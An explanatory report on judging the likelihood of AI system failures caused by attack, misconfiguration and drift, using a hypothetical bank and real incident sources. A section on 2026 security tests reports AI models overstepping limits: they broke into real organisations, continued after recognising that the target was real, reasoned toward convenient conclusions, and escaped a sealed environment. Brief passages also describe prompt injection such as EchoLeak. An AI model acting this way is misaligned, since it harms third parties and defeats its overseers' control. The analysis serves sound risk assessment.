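# Likelihood of AI system failures from attack, misconfiguration and drift

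## Three causes of AI system failure and what likelihood means

Assessing the risk of running an AI system means judging how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Likelihood is usually harder to judge. Failures that look the same from outside can come from an attack, a wrong setting, or changes in the world since the developers trained the model, and these causes have little in common.

A hypothetical bank runs the same version of a document-screening model at 40 branches. Clerks scan customers' payslips and tax statements, and the model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for whether the bank should accept it. The bank accepts documents that score above 0.90 and sends the rest to a human checker. One year, a forger reworks a payslip until it scores 0.97, and the bank accepts it. Some months later, an update to the surrounding software resets the threshold to 0.50, so the bank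 accepts doubtful documents without a human check. Then the tax office introduces a new layout for its statements. The training data contains nothing like it, so valid statements score 0.30 and honest customers wait weeks for their loans.

All three failures lead to the same complaint at the counter, that the screening got it wrong, but they have different causes. The forger deliberately worked against the bank, and whoever shipped the update made a mistake. The new layout caused errors without anyone at the bank doing anything.

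### Failure, fault and error

Engineers have argued for decades over the terms error, fault and failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard vocabulary for systems and software engineering. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form that an error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. In the bank's case, the engineer's slip is the error and the value 0.50 in the settings file is the fault. The failure occurs only when a doubtful payslip passes, which may be weeks later.

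Another widely used scheme reverses the first two terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Readers of reports from both traditions have to check which order applies. Both schemes put failure last, as an event in what the system delivers. The paper adds that many errors never cause a failure. A list of weaknesses that a security team found, or of alarms from a drift monitor, is therefore not a count of failures.

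The standard's definition of failure is too narrow for AI systems in one respect. Khlaaf insists that safety concerns the harm a system can do even while it meets its specification. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) likewise counts outcomes that are formally correct but completely unsafe as failures. A workable definition of failure is therefore an event in which a deployed AI system does not perform its required function within stated limits, or causes harm while running. The harm condition is less precise, since people disagree about harm more than they do about a missed specification.

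### Attack, misconfiguration and drift

A deliberate attack is an action by a person or group meant to make an AI system fail, leak or act against its owner or users. The forged payslip is an attack through the input. Other attackers contaminate the training data, copy the model by querying it, or tamper with it before the customer downloads it. Systems built on language models also face prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the system reads and the system follows them. A line of white text on a payslip would be enough. Of the 11 kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, seven involve no breach of access in the traditional sense. The forger, for example, uses the system as any other customer would, so the access log shows nothing unusual.

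Misuse is a separate matter. It means using a working AI system to harm others, as in fraud. If the forger wrote the payslip with a chatbot, they both misused the chatbot and attacked the bank's model.

Misconfiguration is a wrong, missing or conflicting setting, permission or version in the system or its surroundings. The model itself may still work correctly. At the bank, it gave the same scores before and after the update, and only the number beside them had changed.

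Distribution drift is a change, after training, in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The mathematics is short. Write $X$ for the inputs, $y$ for the correct answers and $P_t(X,y)$ for how often each combination turns up at time $t$. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say that drift has occurred when $P_t(X,y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,y)$, and they split the quantity in two:

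$$P_t(X,y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y \mid X)$$

Either factor can change. If only $P(X)$ changes, the mix of inputs is different but the right answer for any given input is the same. The new tax layout is one example, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives another, a business whose customers' demographics shift over the years. Some researchers call this "virtual" drift because the true boundary between right and wrong answers stays where it was. The name slightly understates the risk, because a model learns the boundary only where it had data and can go badly wrong on inputs from elsewhere.

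If $P(y \mid X)$ changes, the correct answer for the same input can change. Suppose a regulator rules that payslips more than two months old no longer count. Some payslips that were acceptable on Friday are unacceptable on Monday, although the documents themselves are the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the general case, a change in the threshold above which a value counts as positive. This is easy to confuse with the bank's bad update, since both leave the system with the wrong threshold, but the ruling changes the rule outside the system, whereas the update changed the system itself. Lu and colleagues note that in practice the inputs and their relation to the correct answers often change together.

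Papers define drift differently, so two published drift figures may measure different things. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term only when the relation between inputs and answers changes but the mix of inputs does not. It calls a change in the mix of inputs "covariate shift". It uses "label shift" when the share of each answer changes but the typical examples of each stay the same, as when forgeries become more common but look no different.

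A model change is an alteration of the deployed model itself, such as a provider's update under an unchanged name. It can also change the model's accuracy without any action by the model's owner. $P(X)$ and $P(y \mid X)$ stay the same, but the function that turns inputs into outputs is different. To the bank this looks like drift, and people often classify it as drift, but it happens when somebody makes the change on a particular day, as with a software release. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a form of development, which can introduce new faults.

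### Where the split between intentional and unintentional failures comes from

The division of failures by intent predates the commercial use of machine learning. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, began moderating an online forum on computer mishaps in 1985 and condensed its cases into a book, *Computer-Related Risks* (1995). The book has a section on accidental versus intentional causes, and its preface lists malice alongside inadvertence, incompetence and events that nobody controls, such as natural disasters. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reprints Neumann's table of risk sources. Only one of the table's ten rows is wilful misuse, while faulty upgrades and inadvertent mistakes in operation each have their own row. Research on dependable computing, which had long dealt with unintended faults, came to the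 same division by adding intentional malicious faults, a step that Avižienis and colleagues date to a 1992 book.

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard applied the split to machine learning in 2019. They listed 11 attacks in one table and six unintended failures, including distributional shift, in another. The second table omits misconfiguration because they focused on failures specific to machine learning, so a reader who uses the taxonomy as a checklist will overlook an ordinary cause of failure. Later work divided failures in much the same way. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, separates accidental failures, including drift, from those an adversary induces, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) pairs adversarial inputs with operating conditions that differ from those in training.

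Intent can be a matter of degree. Scott and Yampolskiy use four levels: accidental, negligent (nobody foresaw the failure, but somebody could have), intentional without malice, and malicious. They concede that placing a case on this scale involves some subjective judgement. Any statement of cause also involves judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define even a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A root cause is therefore the cause to which an investigator assigns a failure under a stated rule. The rule matters in mixed cases, such as a forgery that succeeds because a threshold was set wrongly.

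### Causes outside the three

Many failures have causes other than attack, misconfiguration or drift. Some come from software bugs. Khlaaf mentions one in which a "not a number" value led to uncontrolled acceleration. Hardware can also break, or flip a bit and keep running. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, describes a fault at Facebook that occasionally returned a file size of zero for a valid file. Decompression then failed, and entries went missing from the output database with no obvious sign of a problem. Users also make errors, such as scanning the wrong side of a page.

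AI agents can fail in another way. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line or a payment system. It can delete the wrong folder even when its permissions are set as its owner intended and no attacker is involved. Incident counts include failures from all of these causes, so an assessor who sorts every incident into attack, misconfiguration or drift will overcount whichever category receives the incidents that fit none of the three.

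### From exposure to risk

Calling a failure "likely" requires numbers with units. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank records two failures across its 40 sites in a year, at different sites and for unrelated reasons.

| Term | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, counted in system-years, requests, tasks or changes | 40 sites × 1 year = 40 system-years |
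| Failure rate | Failures divided by exposure | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 per system-year |
| Probability | The chance of at least one failure in a stated period | $1 - e^{-0.05}$ ≈ 0.049 for one site in one year |
| Likelihood class | A named band of frequency or probability | 0.001 < 0.049 < 0.1, hence "occasional" |
| Severity | The size of the loss or harm if the failure occurs | 4 hours' stoppage × 5,000 euros an hour = 20,000 euros |
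| Risk | Probability multiplied by severity | 0.049 × 20,000 = 980 euros per site and year |

A system-year is one deployed system operating for one year. The rate and the probability are nearly equal here because both are small, but only a rate can exceed 1. For the bank as a whole, the expected number of failures is two a year, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 0.86. The formula assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate.

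A likelihood class means almost nothing without a unit. The band in the table comes from Khlaaf's worked example about biased output from a language model, where "occasional" covers probabilities between one in a thousand and one in ten. With the same model and the same two failures, the rate for one branch falls inside that band, while the rate for all 40 branches together is far above it. If the branches screened two million documents that year, the rate per document is one in a million, far below the band.

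Khlaaf scores a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, in the usual way, by multiplying its probability by its severity. She acknowledges that probability is the weak factor. Working out how likely an AI-based system is to fail remains an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

### Why one yearly frequency means different things

The practice of quoting failures per year comes largely from hardware. Components fail at random from wear or radiation, so engineers can measure the mean time between failures and apply the figure reasonably well to the next batch. Software failures, as Khlaaf stresses, are instead systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and will recur under the same conditions until someone removes that cause. A yearly figure for an AI system therefore depends heavily on how often those conditions occur.

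Attackers create the conditions for failure, choosing the target and the moment to suit themselves. An outside fault can do damage only if the system already has a weakness, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, so the rate of successful attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Ten attempts a year with a one-in-twenty chance each give 0.5 successes a year. With no attempts the rate is zero, though the weakness is unchanged. Attacks are also spread unevenly over time. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who copied a credit-risk model on the BigML platform with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Once the bank's forger has a payslip that scores 0.97, it will probably score about the same at all 40 branches that afternoon. A year with no recorded successful attacks may mean that defences were strong, that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed.

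People introduce misconfigurations when they change a system. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services entered a wrong command during routine maintenance and shut down a number of servers; according to *Robust AI*, devices that relied on the Alexa assistant stopped responding for several hours. Neumann's (2015) running index of cases, *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, lists an upgrade in Norway that was meant to initialise 280 new disks. An erroneous keystroke wiped a data warehouse instead, and half the country's banks were offline for a week. Exposure to such failures is best measured by the number of changes. If one update in a hundred goes wrong, monthly updates produce 0.12 failures a year and weekly ones 0.52. If an update goes to every site at once, failures at different sites are no longer independent, because all 40 branches fail together or none does.

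Drift accumulates with time since training. When a model goes live, its inputs usually resemble its training data fairly well, but forms, customers and rules can change in any month after that. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden drift from drift that stretches over a long period, and they also allow for old conditions that return. The tax office's new layout caused no failures before its release, but it could then affect every new statement until someone retrained the model. A yearly failure rate averaged over new and old models therefore doesn't describe either group. Calculating that rate also requires deciding when a slow decline in accuracy becomes a failure, for instance when the share of correct decisions drops below 95%.

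Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If a bank freezes its software to avoid bad updates, its model becomes outdated. Retraining every month helps the model keep up with new forms, but it also creates twelve chances a year to get a setting wrong.

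## Deciding which cause a failure belongs to

A single failure at the hypothetical bank can have two causes. Suppose the bad update lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 in March, and in April the bank accepts a forged payslip that scores 0.62. The fraud team will probably record an attack and the software team a misconfiguration, and both have good reasons. Anyone who counts failures by cause must classify such cases consistently, so they need a procedure before the first incident.

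### A procedure in four steps

1. State the failure: what the system delivered, when, and which limit it broke. Name no cause yet.
2. List the contributing conditions, meaning every departure from normal or intended operation that may have helped to bring the failure about.
3. Ask of each condition whether the failure would have happened without it. Keep those whose removal would have prevented it.
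4. Apply a rule, written down beforehand, that picks one of the remaining conditions as the root cause. Record the others beside it.

For the April payslip, the first step might produce "the bank accepted a forged payslip without a human check". The list of conditions might include the forgery, the threshold of 0.50, the engineers' failure to test the update, and the lack of an alarm on the number of acceptances. Without the forgery, there would have been no failure. With the threshold at 0.90, the payslip would have gone to a human checker, and a test of the update would probably have caught the wrong setting. A weekly alarm would have come too late for this payslip, so the lack of an alarm comes off the list.

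The result is different for the forger's other payslip, which scored 0.97 and so passes at either threshold. Even if it had arrived in April, while the setting was wrong, the third step would rule out misconfiguration and leave only the attack.

The third step can go wrong when either of two faults is enough to cause the failure. If the update had lowered the threshold and also switched off the human check, correcting only one fault would not prevent the failure, and the investigator would wrongly rule out both. The investigator then has to correct them together.

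For the second step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three groups of causes to look for: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The approach draws on aviation and other fields where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how an AI agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind. These errors are the most direct cause of an incident, but they arise from the other two groups, so an investigator who concludes only that the model misunderstood has not yet found the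 underlying cause.

The third step needs evidence, mainly logs of inputs and outputs, a record of changes to the system, and details of the tools in use. Some of this evidence is kept only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

A simple rule for the fourth step is to choose attack if an attacker's action was necessary, otherwise misconfiguration, otherwise drift, and otherwise "other". An operations team may prefer to put misconfiguration first, since it can correct a setting but cannot do much about forgers. Either order is defensible if it stays the same throughout the count. Recording how certain each label is also helps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one classification scheme that marks every technical cause as "known"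 or "potential".

### A fall in answer quality that came from the servers

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. To an outsider, the cause could have been drift or a change of model under the same name. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described only the symptom, which is the right way to begin. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) then attributed the complaints to three infrastructure faults that overlapped in time.

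The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for an upcoming, much longer input limit. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers deployed a misconfiguration to another group of servers, and some answers to English questions then contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault arose when new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

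The load-balancing change shows why the first step needs to give the failure's size as well as describe it. Without that change, some requests would still have gone to the wrong servers, but far fewer. The change therefore counts as a cause if the failure is stated as "more than 5% of requests in one hour went to the wrong servers", but not if it is stated as "some requests went to the wrong servers".

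In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking the compiler bug. Their incomplete diagnosis of the first incident therefore contributed to the next.

The corrupted characters count as a misconfiguration under the rule above, and Anthropic also calls them that. The routing error is probably a misconfiguration too, but the engineers fixed it by changing the routing logic, so another labeller could reasonably call it a bug. The compiler fault is a software bug and goes under "other". One kind of complaint therefore adds three entries to the count, none of them under attack or drift.

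In practice, engineers carry out the third step by rolling back one change and watching whether the failure stops. They observed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code there. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. The bug is labeled "known" for Haiku 3.5 and only "potential" for Sonnet 4.

The diagnosis took weeks because Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in dispelling the suspicion that it had cut quality to save computing power. Engineers at other companies also misjudge causes at first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative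 AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers at Microsoft had to pass many generative AI incidents from one team to another.

### Drift or a broken data pipeline

Companies usually detect drift with a monitor that compares current inputs with older ones. The alarm can go off because the world changed or because the data pipeline changed. The pipeline is the software that collects raw records, joins tables and computes the features, which are the values a model reads.

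Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate the true values $X$ from the recorded values $X^*$. The two are related by

$$P(X^*) = \sum_x P(X^* \mid X = x)\,P(X = x)$$

The factor $P(X = x)$ describes the world, and $P(X^* \mid X = x)$ describes the pipeline. Monitoring only $X^*$ cannot show which of them changed.

Their example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a join, the step that matches users to their listening records, may have failed for some users, and the pipeline may have filled the gaps with zeros. Recorded activity then drops in much the same way, but subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The failed join also changes the relation between recorded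 inputs and correct answers, because many users with a recorded zero are active and likely to stay. A pipeline fault can therefore look like both kinds of drift, a change in $P(X)$ and a change in $P(y \mid X)$.

The researchers also measured the error that results when an analyst guesses the wrong cause. They set activity to zero in a random half of the rows, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with a standard method that assumes the population has changed. The estimate was off by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 when they assumed that nothing had changed. When users' behaviour really had changed, the standard method was off by 0.01.

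Several sources suggest that pipeline faults are common, but none gives their share of all apparent drift, so practitioners' reports justify saying "often" but not giving a percentage. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, six engineers described missing or corrupted data that made performance drop sharply, while participants on the whole worried little about slow, natural drift. *AI Total* (2021), which covers models that detect malicious software, reports that the pipeline is often the first point of failure. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Meta, where a model can have tens of thousands of features, engineering bugs almost always corrupt some of them. Many of these corruptions do no harm, because a model can lose an unimportant feature and still predict about as well.

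The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Retraining can help when the world has changed since the model was trained, but if the data pipeline is broken, retraining fits the model to corrupted data. Shankar and colleagues point out that testing on data held back from training, the usual safeguard, may not catch this because the held-back data probably contains the same corruption. When engineers repair the pipeline, performance drops again because the model has been fitted to the faulty data.

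The speed of the decline is weak evidence of its cause. Broken software tends to cause sudden drops and natural drift is often gradual, but drift can be sudden too, as with the tax office's new layout. Three checks are more informative.

The first check is to replay old inputs. The bank keeps a few hundred scans from a month when the screening worked, along with their scores, and runs them through today's system. If the scores match, the new documents are the more likely cause. If they differ, something inside the system has changed, and the bank can then run the stored features through the model alone. If those scores still match the old ones, the fault is in the pipeline.

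Replay misses any fault that occurs before the bank saves its copies, such as a new scanner setting that blurs the page. It can also miss intermittent faults. With Anthropic's compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a single replay would have proved little.

Comparing schemas takes less work. A schema lists the fields that a system expects, with their types and permitted ranges, so a comparison finds a missing column or text where a number should be. But it can miss wrong values. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a volume of symposium papers, gives the example of a software release that sends amounts in cents instead of euros. The field is still a number and may well be within range, but every value is a hundred times too large. Shankar and colleagues call schema checks necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have some of these checks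 and still suffer corrupted data.

Comparing raw with processed data would reveal that a pipeline had switched from euros to cents. The engineer takes the same source values in the old and new periods and compares the features the pipeline made from them. If a salary of 3,000 euros became 3,000 in January and 300,000 in June, the pipeline changed. Leest and colleagues express this as a comparison of $P(X^* \mid Z)$ between the two periods, where $Z$ is the source data and $X^*$ is the features. They add records of failed joins, the age of the data, and the software version that produced each feature. The method works only for the parts of the pipeline where someone kept such records.

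The world and the pipeline can both change in the same week, so a positive check for one cause does not rule out the other. An alarm may also indicate neither. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) warn in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that statistical tests on thousands of features produce many alarms with no clear effect on accuracy. If the system still performs within its limits, there is no failure to attribute.

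### Security tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, the difficulty was in telling a wrong setting apart from the conduct of AI agents as the cause of a failure. To test whether a model can break into computers, developers give it a fictional network and tell it to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a model reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations. The model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines did have access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular.

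The open connection was a necessary condition in all six runs. Other conditions include the false statement in the prompt, the lack of stated limits on where to search, and the absence of live monitoring. The false statement is a "potential" condition because Anthropic thought a truthful prompt might have changed the models' behaviour.

The models' conduct also belongs on the list, because it varied. One model continued in all four of its runs after it had written in its reasoning that the target was real. Another noted that its plan would be an attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third stopped once it had worked out that the target was real, but it had already gained access. Stopping at the first sign that the target was real would have limited the damage in at least some of these runs.

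In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also covered an incident from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so the wider attribution was not based only on the July cases.

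In the British incident, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorised actions. In another case that summer, OpenAI's models left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's six runs from reaching anyone, but similar events also happen without a misconfiguration. An assessor who classifies them all as misconfiguration and then assumes correct settings would underestimate the remaining likelihood of failure.

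All four Anthropic cases in a later, larger review also came from tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The outlet had earlier traced three breaches at three laboratories to one vendor. A count should give such failures a common reference, because several failures caused by one supplier's mistake are weaker evidence of how often suppliers make mistakes than the same number of unrelated failures.

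The affected organisations could reasonably log these incidents as intrusions, but the incidents are not deliberate attacks in a count of AI system failures, because nobody set out to make an AI system fail or to turn it against its owner.

### Breaches through a missing control

The models in Anthropic's tests got in by basic means that human intruders also use, including weak passwords and services that required no login. Suppose an outsider discovers that the administration page of the bank's screening system has no password, and copies 3,000 stored payslips. The theft would not have happened without the outsider, and a password would probably have prevented it. Both the outsider's action and the missing password remain as possible causes after the third step, and we can choose between them only by applying the rule.

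An assessor can separate the effect of attackers from the effect of settings by splitting the attack rate into the number of attempts and the share that succeed, which depends largely on the settings. If 20 outsiders a year try the page and one in a hundred would get past a password, the bank can expect 0.2 breaches a year with a password and up to 20 without one. An assessor who records only "attack" as the cause leaves out the settings, which the bank can change.

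A missing control is not always a misconfiguration. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. A message with hidden instructions could make it reveal private data without the user clicking anything. Ezell and colleagues list the assistant's access to the inbox as a contributing factor, along with the surrounding code, which did not filter the malicious message or block the harmful output. They could not establish from public information whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway.

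A failure can be classed as misconfiguration if the operator could have prevented it with a setting that already existed. An administration page without a password meets that definition. The lack of a filter that the manufacturer has yet to build does not, and is better recorded as a design weakness. Researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft, which then fixed it. Unless someone also used it against a real customer, it is a weakness and does not belong in a count of failures.

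### How the counting rule changes the shares

The ten incidents below are invented. In three of them an attack succeeded only because of a misconfiguration.

| Incident | Attack first | Misconfiguration first | Both recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged payslip scores 0.97 | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| 2. Hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak a file | Attack | Attack | Attack |
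| 3. Outsider copies files through a page with no password | Attack | Misconfiguration | Both |
| 4. Outsider uses an access key from a public folder | Attack | Misconfiguration | Both |
| 5. Forged payslip scores 0.62 with the threshold at 0.50 | Attack | Misconfiguration | Both |
| 6. Update lowers the threshold and doubtful scans pass | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration |
| 7. Half the servers run the wrong model version | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration |
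| 8. Missing permission cuts the model off from its data | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration |
| 9. New form layout lowers the scores of valid documents | Drift | Drift | Drift |
| 10. Compiler bug garbles the output | Other | Other | Other |

| Share of the ten incidents | Attack first | Misconfiguration first | Both recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Misconfiguration | 30% | 60% | 60% |
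| Drift | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 130% |

For the same incidents, the most common cause is attack under one rule and misconfiguration under the other. Changing the rule can also put attack failures in a different likelihood class. If these were the bank's failures over 40 system-years, the chance of at least one attack failure at a given site in a given year would be about 0.05 with two attacks and 0.12 with five. The "occasional" band in Khlaaf's example ends at 0.1, so 0.05 falls within it and 0.12 falls above it.

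Recording both causes of a failure keeps the most information, as long as nobody adds up the columns as if they counted separate incidents. Correct settings would have prevented six of the ten failures, and stopping every attacker would have prevented five. Doing both would have prevented eight rather than eleven, because three incidents are in both groups.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people labelling the same incidents agree beyond chance. It is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If one labeller puts attack first and the other puts misconfiguration first, they agree on seven of the ten incidents and would agree on three by chance, so kappa is $(0.7 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.3)$, or about 0.57.

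Both labellers in this example read every incident correctly, so more careful reading would not bring their labels into agreement. Sidhu and colleagues accept some of this variation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and schemes designed for different questions can coexist. Two percentages for the same cause are comparable only if the people who produced them used the same rule for mixed cases.

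## Where failure counts come from and what they miss

The three failures at the hypothetical bank would leave records in different places. The fraud team would tell the police about the forged payslip, and a local newspaper might report it. The bad update would end up as a ticket in the bank's internal log. The new tax layout might show up only as a longer wait for loans, which nobody would record as an AI failure. A count of failures would therefore include mostly forgeries if it came from newspapers and mostly bad updates if it came from the bank's tickets.

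### Why a count of incidents is not a probability

In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) set up a public repository of reliability data. They warn that its incident records can give insight into causes but can't be used to infer how probable an incident is, because the total number of deployed systems is unknown and some incidents may go unreported.

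Both gaps show up in a simple formula. For failures from cause $c$,

$$R_c = E \times \lambda_c \times q_c$$

where $R_c$ is the number of reported failures, $E$ the exposure in system-years, $\lambda_c$ the failure rate and $q_c$ the share of such failures that somebody reports. An incident database supplies only $R_c$. Suppose it holds 100 attacks from one year, and half of all attacks get reported. If 10,000 systems were running, the rate is 100 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5) = 0.02 attacks per system-year. If a million were running, it is 0.0002.

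Comparing causes with one another removes the effect of exposure, which is the same for all of them, but not the effect of differences in how often each cause is reported. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are misconfigurations. If the press covers 20% of the attacks and 1% of the misconfigurations, it reports 20 attacks and 9 misconfigurations. Attacks then make up 69% of the reported failures but only 10% of all failures.

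### The AI Incident Database

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. It collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. That is about four reports per incident, so a count of reports partly measures press attention.

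By the end of July the incident numbers had reached 1618. Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on where the editors look. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that faked videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the latest 148 incidents concern Kosovo. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. The totals for past years also keep changing because some entries arrive late. Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to warn millions of people in February 2023, but the case entered the database only in 2026.

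Journalists also prefer to report serious harm over minor errors such as a misread payslip. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 126 incidents up to October 2021, in which researchers identified 72 as reliability failures. Of those 72, 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. It is hard to believe that the share is that high among all AI failures.

This way of collecting cases probably misses misconfiguration and drift more than other causes. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Anyone could see the car in the water, but investigating whether the cause was a wrong setting, an outdated model or a weakness the car had always had would require access to its logs.

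A second public source has the same limits. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to pick AI incidents out of news coverage. If the two sources agreed on a trend, that would only weakly confirm it, since both depend on what journalists choose to cover.

### How a language model labels the incidents

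The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes an AI Incident Tracker based on the same database. A language model reads the raw reports on each incident and picks one option in each of several fields: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, whether it came before or after deployment, and which type of risk the incident involved. The model also rates the severity of the harm.

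"Intentional" here covers any outcome that somebody expected while pursuing a goal. This includes a forger deceiving a bank's model and a swindler cloning a voice with a model that works properly. It might also include a company secretly scoring job applicants, although nobody in that case is attacking anything.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then agreed on a label for each field. Eight language models classified the same incidents. Every model matched the agreed labels on cause more often than the two people had initially matched each other.

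The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about intent in particular. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the score for cause combines intent with timing and with whether a human or an AI caused the incident. Timing is easy to classify because nearly all incidents in the database happened after deployment. The reviewers were also told to use only the reports they were given, as the models did. Agreement therefore shows that people and models read the same articles in the same way, and both would probably repeat any error in the articles about the cause.

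### What lies behind the rise in intentional incidents

About half of all incidents in the tracker are labeled "intentional", and the MIT AI Risk Repository found that their share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The tracker's other findings suggest that this rise reflects misuse of AI systems rather than attacks on them. Over the same years, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents, while the share from lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The most common purpose is making deepfake videos, which typically show real people doing or saying things they never did, and in most of these cases the generator does what its user wants.

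The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page allows a rough check. In August 2026 it showed labels from the same scheme for 988 incidents.

| Label | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (part of the 283) | 193 | 20% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |

The intentional share is lower here than in the tracker, where it is half, perhaps because these labels cover fewer of the recent incidents. Attacks on AI systems belong to the privacy and security group, which also includes leaks that involve no attacker. Even if all 76 incidents in that group were deliberate attacks, they would make up only 18% of the intentional incidents. The 283 cases of misuse could make up as much as 68%. Other groups may include a few attacks, such as users goading a chatbot into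 producing insults, but there would have to be very many of them for attacks to make up a large share of the intentional incidents.

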